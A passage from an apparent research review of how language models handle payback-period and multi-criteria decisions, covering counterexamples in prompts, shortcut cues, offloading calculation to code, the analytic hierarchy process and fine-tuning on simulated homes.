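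Some of the larger gains came mostly from the extra text. On grade-school problems, adding wrong answers to the prompt raised Command R+'s accuracy from 69.7% to 79.9%. Adding six more correct examples instead, which made the prompt about as long, raised it to 77.2%. But across all the tasks in the study, which included marking and correcting other answers, the prompts with wrong answers beat the longer correct-only prompts more than 80% of the time.

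Explaining the error did not help further. Accuracy was 1.9 points lower with explanations than with just the two answers. This is evidence against including the last sentence of the Menu 1 counterexample, which explains why A loses. However, the wrong answers in these prompts came from weaker models and contained various mistakes. Explanations may be more useful when every example shows the same mistake.

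*Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025) uses wrong examples less directly, to search for additional correct ones to put in the prompt. For payback, that would mean starting from a menu the model got wrong and looking for similar menus that were solved correctly.

Correct examples in a prompt can also lower a model's accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the questions in their examples and updated the answers to match. Every example remained correct, but accuracy on new questions could still fall substantially, especially with smaller models and harder tasks. A counterexample therefore needs testing even when its arithmetic is correct.

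### Near-identical cases with opposite answers

Menus 1 and 2 differ in one number, so a model that has just read the first might reuse that menu's answer for the second. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that when an example and a question share a lot of wording, reasoning models sometimes treat them as equivalent and copy the example's intermediate steps or even its conclusion.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in an older experiment, reported in *DecodingTrust*. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 an example that was nearly identical to the question but had the other answer. In one task, the models had to say whether a sentence contained an adjective, and the example was the same sentence with the adjective added or removed. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 81% without an example to 99% with one, and GPT-3.5's rose from 55% to 100%. When the task was to judge whether one sentence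 follows from another, GPT-4's accuracy stayed at about 90%.

The improvement doesn't show whether the models understood the difference between the two sentences or just reversed the example's answer. Each question had two possible answers, and the example's answer was always the opposite of the correct one, so a model could score 100% by reversing it. GPT-3.5 can't have done this consistently, because it reached only 57% on a question about verb forms. A payback test would have the same flaw if Menu 1 always came before a question whose correct answer is the cheapest upgrade.

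### What models learn from one-sided examples

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave models four labelled reviews as examples and added the meaningless sentence "This is a shortcut." to those with one label, for example the positive ones. They then added the same sentence to new reviews with the other label. OPT-13B's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 96% to 62%. In a test with eight examples, marking just one was enough to mislead the model.

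In a one-sided payback prompt, the cheapest option always loses, so being the cheapest is a similar cue. But the models tested were small ones from the GPT-2 and OPT families, without instruction tuning, and their examples gave only labels. A payback counterexample also shows the division, which is better for the model to follow than the cue.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with one-sided examples and got mixed results. In one task, the models had to decide whether a sentence such as "the students ran" followed from a longer one. It follows from "the professors knew that the students ran" but not from "the professors believed that the students ran". When all the examples of this form had the answer "doesn't follow", GPT-4 got nearly every question right when the correct answer was one of the two options, but only about 2% right when it was the other.

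However, GPT-4's accuracy had been almost as lopsided without examples, at about 100% and 16%. The same kind of one-sided prompt raised GPT-3.5's overall accuracy from 59% to 78%, and with some other sentence forms, one-sided examples brought GPT-4's accuracy to 100%. Whether one-sided examples teach the wrong rule therefore depends on the model and the task.

Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, studied how models respond to a single exception to a general fact. They described an exception, such as a young amphibian living on land, and offered two explanations. One reversed the fact ("young amphibians do not live in water") and the other named a special condition, such as food or shelter on land. GPT-4 chose the special condition 79.5% of the time.

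In the remaining fifth of cases, GPT-4 didn't choose the condition that would have preserved the general fact. "Avoid the cheapest" is a reversal of this kind, while "the cheapest loses if it saves too little" names a condition. In a second task, GPT-4 had to revise either the general fact or a claim that no special condition was present. It kept the general fact only 15.6% of the time. That result is less worrying for payback, because revising a rule can just mean adding an exception.

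The most detailed recent evidence comes from training rather than prompting. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) first fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B-Base to misread "at most 7" as "below 7". They then trained it on correct answers to counting questions. Almost all of these questions used a list that contained the limit itself, so the misreading gave the wrong count.

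In the longest run, the model's accuracy on lists containing the limit rose from 3% to 88%. But on lists without the limit, where the misreading had done no harm, the share of answers that were too high rose from 7% to 46%. The model had started to include the next number above the limit, for example counting a price of 17 as "at most 16". A test that used only lists containing the limit would have missed this new mistake.

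"Avoid the cheapest" would be the same kind of replacement rule, since it would only reverse which cases the model got right and wrong. However, Chauhan and colleagues could not establish that one-sided questions caused the problem. About 11% of the training answers they could check listed a number above the limit and still reached the right count, so the model may have learned the mistake from those.

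To balance the questions, they asked the model to write some whose lists left out the limit, but it produced none in 2,061 usable attempts. Often it added a condition in words, such as "assuming no value is exactly n", above a list that contained that value. The version without the planted misreading wrote such questions in 27% of its usable attempts. Anyone who asks a model to write a menu in which the cheapest upgrade wins should therefore check the division before putting the menu in a prompt.

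### Corrections and the conditions for using them

A user can also state the correction in words, for example "don't just pick the cheapest". In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) tested 100 instructions that apply only in some situations, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They put each instruction in Mistral-7B's prompt, told the model to follow it only where it applied, and measured how the model's answers changed.

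The first score below measures how much better the model followed the instruction where it applied, from −1 to 1. The second measures how much the model's behaviour changed where the instruction did not apply, from 0 to 1 (lower is better).

| Method | Instruction applies | Instruction doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same, but first reason about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
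| Fine-tuning that includes cases where it doesn't apply | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Having the model reason before answering reduced the unwanted changes, but it reduced the wanted ones by about as much. The model applied the instruction less often, but no more selectively. The fine-tuned model was more selective. Its training included requests that resembled the relevant ones but didn't call for the change, and these served much the same purpose as Menu 2. Mistral-7B is small and old, so current models may apply such instructions more accurately.

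In a newer study, *COUNTERMEM*, Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026) stored corrections from earlier tasks together with the conditions under which they apply, and gave them to a model when it worked on similar tasks. For example, a correction might replace "over 18" with "18 or over" in a database query if the user asked for people aged "at least 18". They also created look-alike tasks in which the correction was wrong, such as a request for people "strictly above" 18.

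On the look-alike tasks, the stored corrections made the outcome worse 11.8% of the time. When the researchers deleted the conditions, this rose to 34.2%. The result supports including the reason A loses, because "A saves so little" indicates when the lesson applies. But the software also used the conditions to filter out unsuitable corrections before the model saw them, so the model may not have needed to judge the conditions. A counterexample that a user pastes into every prompt isn't filtered this way.

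### An experiment on the payback rule

No published study seems to have tested whether counterexamples in the prompt make models less likely to use the rule "take the cheapest" in payback questions. The experiment would be simple to run and would need four versions of the prompt.

| Prompt | What comes before the question |
|---|---|
| No example | Nothing |
| One-sided | Menu 1 with A saving $100 a year, then again with A saving $150 |
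| Balanced | Menu 1 with A saving $100 a year, then again with A saving $300 |
| Irrelevant | Two solved problems of the same length about the fastest of three train routes |

In the one-sided prompt, A takes 15 years and then 10, so B is better both times. The balanced prompt changes only A's second savings figure and what follows from it, so its length and layout are the same. The train problems require adding up the times for each leg of a journey, which shows the model a calculation but no trade-off between cost and savings.

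*Stable but Wrong* (2026) used similar controls in a study of image recognition. It tried to correct a classifier that relied on a small patch added to some pictures. Some of the corrections were counterexamples with the patch, and others were the same pictures without it. The counterexamples reduced the classifier's reliance on the patch by 14.6 percentage points more than the pictures without it did. The study used retraining rather than prompting, but it shows why the control has to match the counterexamples in everything except the cue.

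The test questions should come from a different domain than the counterexamples and form matched pairs. For example, a bakery could choose between a $400 oven timer and a $3,000 oven that saves $600 a year, which pays for itself in five years. In one question, the timer saves $40 a year and takes ten years to pay for itself, so the oven is the better choice. In the other, the timer saves $160 a year and takes 2.5 years, so the timer is better.

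A model that had learned to avoid the cheapest option would choose the oven both times, so its selectivity would be 0. But a test with only the $40 version would make the one-sided prompt look successful.

The one-sided and balanced prompts both demonstrate the worked division, so they should do equally well if models follow it. If models instead copy a pattern in the answers, the one-sided prompt should make them reject the timer even when it pays back first. Comparing both prompts with the irrelevant examples would show how much of any improvement came from having solved problems of any kind in the prompt.

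The researchers should repeat the one-sided and balanced prompts without the sentences that explain why A wins or loses. Alazraki and colleagues' results suggest that removing these sentences would make little difference, while the COUNTERMEM result suggests that it would cause more mistakes. The researchers should also vary the order of the examples and the options.

Another set of questions should ask for something other than the shortest payback, such as the lowest upfront cost. The cheapest option is then correct by definition, and a model that avoids it has overgeneralized from the counterexamples. Even examples that seem irrelevant could have this effect, since unanswered shopping questions earlier in a prompt changed which products models chose.

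If the questions state the savings, a strong current model may get nearly every pair right without any examples. The experiment could then show only whether the examples do harm, so it should also include smaller models and questions that omit the savings. On those questions, a counterexample can't supply the figures, but it might prompt the model to estimate them or ask for them. With 800 pairs for each prompt, the margin of error on a difference in selectivity between two prompts would be at most about 0.07.

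## Formal decision methods, calculation and fine-tuning

Even with a good prompt, the model has to calculate or weigh the criteria in free-form text. Researchers have also tried handing the calculation to a program, deriving weights with a formal procedure, and training the model on solved cases.

### Letting a program divide and rank

For a payback question, the model can read the costs and savings from the user's message and leave the rest to a program. Menu 1 needs only a few lines of Python:

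```python
menu = {"A": (1500, 100), "B": (6000, 800), "C": (12000, 1000)}

def payback(upgrade):
    cost, savings = menu[upgrade]
    return cost / savings if savings > 0 else float("inf")

print(sorted(menu, key=payback))
```

The output is B, C, A. An upgrade that saves nothing would come last. The ranking is correct as long as the figures are, even if the model has learned to link low prices with quick payback.

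The answer can still be wrong if the model enters a wrong figure or writes a wrong formula.

| What happens | Ranked first in Menu 1 |
|---|---|
| Figures and formula are right | B |
| The user gives B's savings as $67 a month, and the model enters 67 as the yearly figure | C |
| The model divides savings by cost but still sorts from lowest to highest | A |
| The model writes a program that sorts by cost | A |

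The last row is the payback shortcut written as code. A developer can catch both faulty programs by running them on Menus 1 and 2, where the answers are known. This check won't catch the monthly figure, because the program itself is correct.

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) divides medical calculations into three steps: finding the values in a patient's notes, recalling the formula and doing the arithmetic. A mistake in any step can make the answer wrong. Recalling the formula includes choosing the right version, just as calculating a payback period involves choosing between simple and discounted payback.

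Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, tested a system in which a program handles the formula and the arithmetic. Their test has 1,100 questions, each requiring one of 55 medical calculators. The system looked up each calculator's rules, and GPT-5.5 turned them into a Python program, with up to four rounds of repairs if the program failed on any of eight solved cases. Qwen3-8B, a small model the researchers had fine-tuned for this job, then read the patient notes and filled in the values.

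The system got 86.7% of the answers right, compared with 62.7% for the best prompt with one worked example and 69.5% for a Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned to answer directly. Some of the gain probably comes from looking up the rules and using a stronger model to write the programs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running code.

The small model extracted 97.5% of the values correctly, but each calculator needs about six values on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all six right is 0.975⁶, or about 86%, which is close to the accuracy of the whole system. Zhong and colleagues also trace the remaining failures mainly to extracting values and to the answer format the test requires. A menu of three upgrades also has six figures, but copying them from a clear list is much easier than finding them in a doctor's notes.

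Wrong formulas are more common when a model writes a new program for every question. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviews 100 errors that remained when a model answered finance questions this way. Retrieving the wrong facts caused 9% of them, faulty questions or reference answers caused 7%, and the rest were errors of logic. In one, the program calculated a signed difference when the correct answer was the size of the change.

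Giving a model the relevant formulas helps it calculate accurately. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of 3,133 financial functions, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 83.2% to 91.6%. It makes sense for a person to write and test the payback formula once, so that the model only has to supply the figures.

Code can't supply missing savings, which ChatGPT o3 still had to guess when it wrote Python in the retrofit study.

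### Turning comparisons into weights

The weights of the criteria have to come from the owner of the heat pump, because no program can work out how much quietness is worth to her. The *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), which Thomas Saaty described in a 1980 book, derives them from her answers to simple questions. She compares the criteria two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (vastly more important), where 3 means slightly more important and 5 means clearly more important. If she rates one criterion 3 against another, the reverse comparison gets 1/3.

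Suppose she rates payback 3 against noise and 5 against emissions, and noise 2 against emissions.

| | Payback | Noise | Emissions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payback | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.648 |
| Noise | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.230 |
| Emissions | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.122 |

The weights take three steps:

1. Add up each column. The totals are 1.53, 4.5 and 8.
2. Divide every entry by its column total. The payback row becomes 0.652, 0.667 and 0.625.
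3. Average each row. The payback row gives 0.648.

Her answers don't quite fit together. If payback is three times as important as noise and five times as important as emissions, noise should be 5/3 times as important as emissions, but she said 2. The *consistency ratio* measures such conflicts. For each row, we multiply the entries by the weights of their columns, add up the results and divide by the row's own weight. For payback, this is

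(1 × 0.648 + 3 × 0.230 + 5 × 0.122) / 0.648 ≈ 3.007.

The average over the three rows, called λ, is 3.004. With *n* criteria and perfectly consistent answers it would be exactly *n*. The consistency ratio is

CR = (λ − *n*) / ((*n* − 1) × RI),

where RI, the *random index*, is a standard value for matrices filled in at random. For three criteria it is 0.58, so her ratio is about 0.003, far below the usual limit of 0.1. If she had instead called emissions three times as important as noise, the ratio would be 0.26 and she should reconsider her answers.

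Finally, she scores each heat pump on each criterion, and AHP combines the scores in a weighted sum, as in the car example.

A low consistency ratio doesn't show that the weights are right. If someone says that upfront cost is nine times as important as each of the other criteria, and that the others are equally important, their judgments are perfectly consistent, but they may still buy the wrong upgrade.

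AHP is also the wrong tool for calculating the payback period, because no fixed weights on cost and savings always give the right ranking. In Menu 1, B costs $4,500 more than A and saves $700 more a year. A weighted sum ranks B first only if a dollar of yearly savings counts for more than 4,500/700, or $6.43, of upfront cost. Suppose instead that A saves $300 a year and B saves $1,100, with the same costs. A then pays back first, in 5 years against 5.5, but a weighted sum ranks A first only if a dollar of yearly savings counts for less than 4,500/800, or $5.63, so no single weight ranks both cases correctly.

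### Language models that carry out AHP

In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) had four small models carry out the whole procedure on 60 legal questions, from proposing and comparing criteria to deriving weights and scoring the possible answers. One question was what type of trademark "Salt" is when a company uses it for packages of sodium chloride (the answer is "generic").

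The researchers compared ordinary prompting with four versions of AHP. The first puts all the instructions in one prompt, and the second spreads them over three turns. The other two divide the work among several *agents*, which are copies of the model with separate jobs. The researchers set up the agents in one of these versions, and a coordinating agent does so in the other.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
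|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AHP | 68.3% | 68.3% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| One prompt | 66.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Three turns | 43.3% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Agents set up by researchers | 36.7% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Agents set up by the model | not tested | not tested | 65.0% | 81.7% |

Only two of the 14 AHP results beat ordinary prompting, both with GPT-4o-mini. The larger gain, from 73.3% to 81.7%, was five questions out of 60, so it could be due to chance. In a test on two university rankings, AHP brought the models' order closer to the official one in two of four comparisons and moved it further away in the other two.

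Criteria closer to those of human annotators did not always lead to more accurate answers. Han and colleagues had another model judge which of three AHP methods produced the most human-like criteria. For Llama 3, the judge chose the three-turn method on 53 of 75 questions, but that method was 25 points less accurate than ordinary prompting.

The arithmetic may be part of the problem. Under the published prompts, the models derive the weights and scores themselves, and the researchers leave automatic consistency checks to future work. One formula in the paper divides each entry by its row total instead of its column total. For the homeowner's matrix, this would give payback a weight of 0.11 and emissions 0.58, reversing her priorities. The formula may only be a misprint, but a short, tested program would avoid the risk of miscalculation.

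People find AHP hard too. Groups of law students, trained by a specialist, produced 20 sets of annotations for the study, and the researchers discarded 12 for invalid or inconsistent criteria. The example matrix printed in the paper has a consistency ratio of about 0.16, so it should have failed the consistency check as well.

Because the legal questions have known answers, this experiment tests whether AHP helps a model classify cases. It can't show whether the weights match what a particular person cares about.

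### Whose preferences do the weights express?

Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested whether models could supply weights for a decision about running a hospital. They took 11 ways of operating an emergency department from an earlier simulation, each with an average waiting time and weekly opening hours for a minor injuries unit. Longer opening hours cost more but shorten the wait, so no option is best on both.

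Two versions of Qwen3.5, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, chose one option from each pair in the role of a patient, a physician or an operations manager. The researchers showed each pair in both orders. They used the choices on 24 pairs to estimate how the models divided weight between waiting time and opening hours in each role, and tested the estimates on the other 31 pairs.

| Model and role | Weight on waiting time | 95% interval | Same choice in both orders |
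|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, patient | 0.70 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 26% |
| 9B, physician | 1.00 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 19% |
| 9B, operations | 1.00 | 0.55 to 1.00 | 23% |
| 27B, patient | 0.75 | 0.71 to 1.00 | 35% |
| 27B, physician | 0.72 | 0.67 to 1.00 | 29% |
| 27B, operations | 0.64 | 0.58 to 0.80 | 61% |

The models mostly chose whichever option came first, and the smaller one did so in 86% to 90% of the test choices. Knowing the waiting times and opening hours clearly improved predictions of their choices in only two of the six cases, when the larger model answered as a patient and as an operations manager. In the other four, the statistical method still produced a weight, but there is little evidence that this weight describes a real trade-off.

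The researchers also asked ten questions per role in which one option had both a shorter wait and fewer opening hours. The larger model always chose that option. The smaller one chose the dominated option in six of 30 answers, all when it was listed first.

Even a reliable weight is hard to interpret without its scale. Here, the researchers scaled waiting time from 85 to 100 minutes and opening hours from 21 to 84 a week. A weight of 0.75 on waiting therefore means that cutting the average wait by one minute is worth

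(0.75 / 15) / (0.25 / 63) = 12.6

extra opening hours a week. A hospital manager can judge that figure more easily than the number 0.75.

Small differences in weight can also change the decision. When the larger model acted as operations manager, the fitted weight was 0.645, while the average over resampled data was 0.662. The first weight leads to a schedule with 48 opening hours a week, and the second to one with 56.

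In a separate experiment, Boresta and colleagues asked three agents for the weights directly. The agents, which ran on a 4-billion-parameter model, represented an outpatient clinic's intake staff, provider and scheduler. They rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. At first, each agent gave more weight than the others to the criterion its role suggested in all 12 cases (three agents under four descriptions of the clinic). After three rounds of exchanging scores, this clearly held in only three cases, and the difference had reversed in six. When the agents also exchanged arguments, it held in one case and had reversed in three. Discussion can therefore erase the differences in priorities that were the reason for having several roles.

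The researchers do not claim that any of these weights represent real patients or staff. A model playing a patient can only estimate what patients want, so a hospital using its weights would still need to ask patients themselves.

In one of the methods in *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a person's written description of their priorities into weights, which a program uses to score every option. The model then examines the top-scoring option, adjusts the weights and repeats the process. The researchers compared the final choice with that person's own ranking of flights, headphones or exam timetables.

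This method worked less well when the person had firm limits. The headphones request included a strict budget and required features, which a weighted sum can't enforce. When the researchers dropped those limits, the method's choices improved considerably. Another method, in which the model picks winners from small batches without using weights, did about equally well with and without the limits. A program could also remove options that break a limit before applying any weights.

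A written description of someone's priorities can also be too vague to show which options they would prefer. When four other people ranked the options from the same description, many of their top choices were not on the original person's list of favourites. For the heat pump, it would be safer to have the homeowner answer the three AHP comparisons herself and let a program calculate the weights, the consistency ratio and each pump's payback period.

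### Training a model on simulated homes

Shu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the information about savings that general models lack. They simulated the energy use of more than 536,000 US homes before and after each of nine upgrades, then used each home's energy prices to calculate the savings. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base to read a plain description of a home and name the three best upgrades for cutting CO2 and the three with the shortest discounted payback. The model also had to estimate each upgrade's cost and effects.

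The model was tested on 2,000 other homes. An answer counted as a hit if the best upgrade was among its three picks. Some tests left out up to 40% of the less important details.

| Goal and description | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CO2, full description | 79.3% | 98.9% |
| CO2, details missing | 82.4% | 98.5% |
| Discounted payback, full description | 49.8% | 93.3% |
| Discounted payback, details missing | 64.8% | 93.2% |

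The 93.3% is not comparable with the 28% that untrained models scored in the group's earlier study, because the two tests differ too much.

| | Earlier study | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 16 packages in ten categories, nearly all with a heat pump | Nine single upgrades, including lighting and solar panels |
| Payback | Simple | Discounted at 3% a year |
| Success | The model's one pick is among the three best | The best option is among the model's three picks |

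The rise from 49.8% to 93.3% is a fairer measure, because it comes from the same test and the same starting model. However, the hit rates leave out answers that a program couldn't read, and the fine-tuned model gave more of those.

The high score may also be partly due to an easy set of options. New lighting filled 36% of the places in the correct payback lists, and solar panels filled 31%. An upgrade can appear only once on a home's list of three, so lighting was probably on nearly every list. A model that named lighting, solar panels and one other upgrade for every home might have scored well too. That would explain why missing details made almost no difference to the fine-tuned model.

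Lighting is also by far the cheapest upgrade in most homes. At the study's prices, it costs about $157 for a 140-square-metre home, compared with $1,652 for air sealing. Always choosing the cheapest upgrade would therefore have meant choosing lighting in most homes, and may often have been right. Shu and colleagues don't report how this rule or a fixed list would have scored, so their result doesn't show that the model learned to weigh costs against savings. Matched pairs in which a change in energy prices reverses the answer would be a better test.

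### What the 95% in "One for All" measures

Wang, Zhang and Mu (2025), in *One for All*, report that models reached the level of human experts on three multi-criteria tasks: rating suppliers, customer satisfaction and air quality. They summarise the F1 scores as about 55% with a plain prompt, 75% with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, and 95% with fine-tuning on 500 examples. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the true labels it finds.

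The first two figures are for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but the third is for three fine-tuned open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The plain-prompt scores varied widely, from 0.31 to 0.60.

The labels are a bigger problem for the claim about experts. Wang and colleagues say the customer and air-quality data include expert ratings, but they also describe the customer data as synthetic. The correct supplier ratings appear to come from a formula with AHP weights. If so, the fine-tuned models' scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on this task would mean they had learned to reproduce the formula.

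The formula gives early delivery a weight of 12.4%, late delivery 7.5% and on-time delivery only 4.5%. If the weights work as scores, as they seem to, a supplier gets more credit for delivering late than on time. A model that agreed perfectly with these labels would have learned that mistake too, and a short program could apply the same formula without any training.
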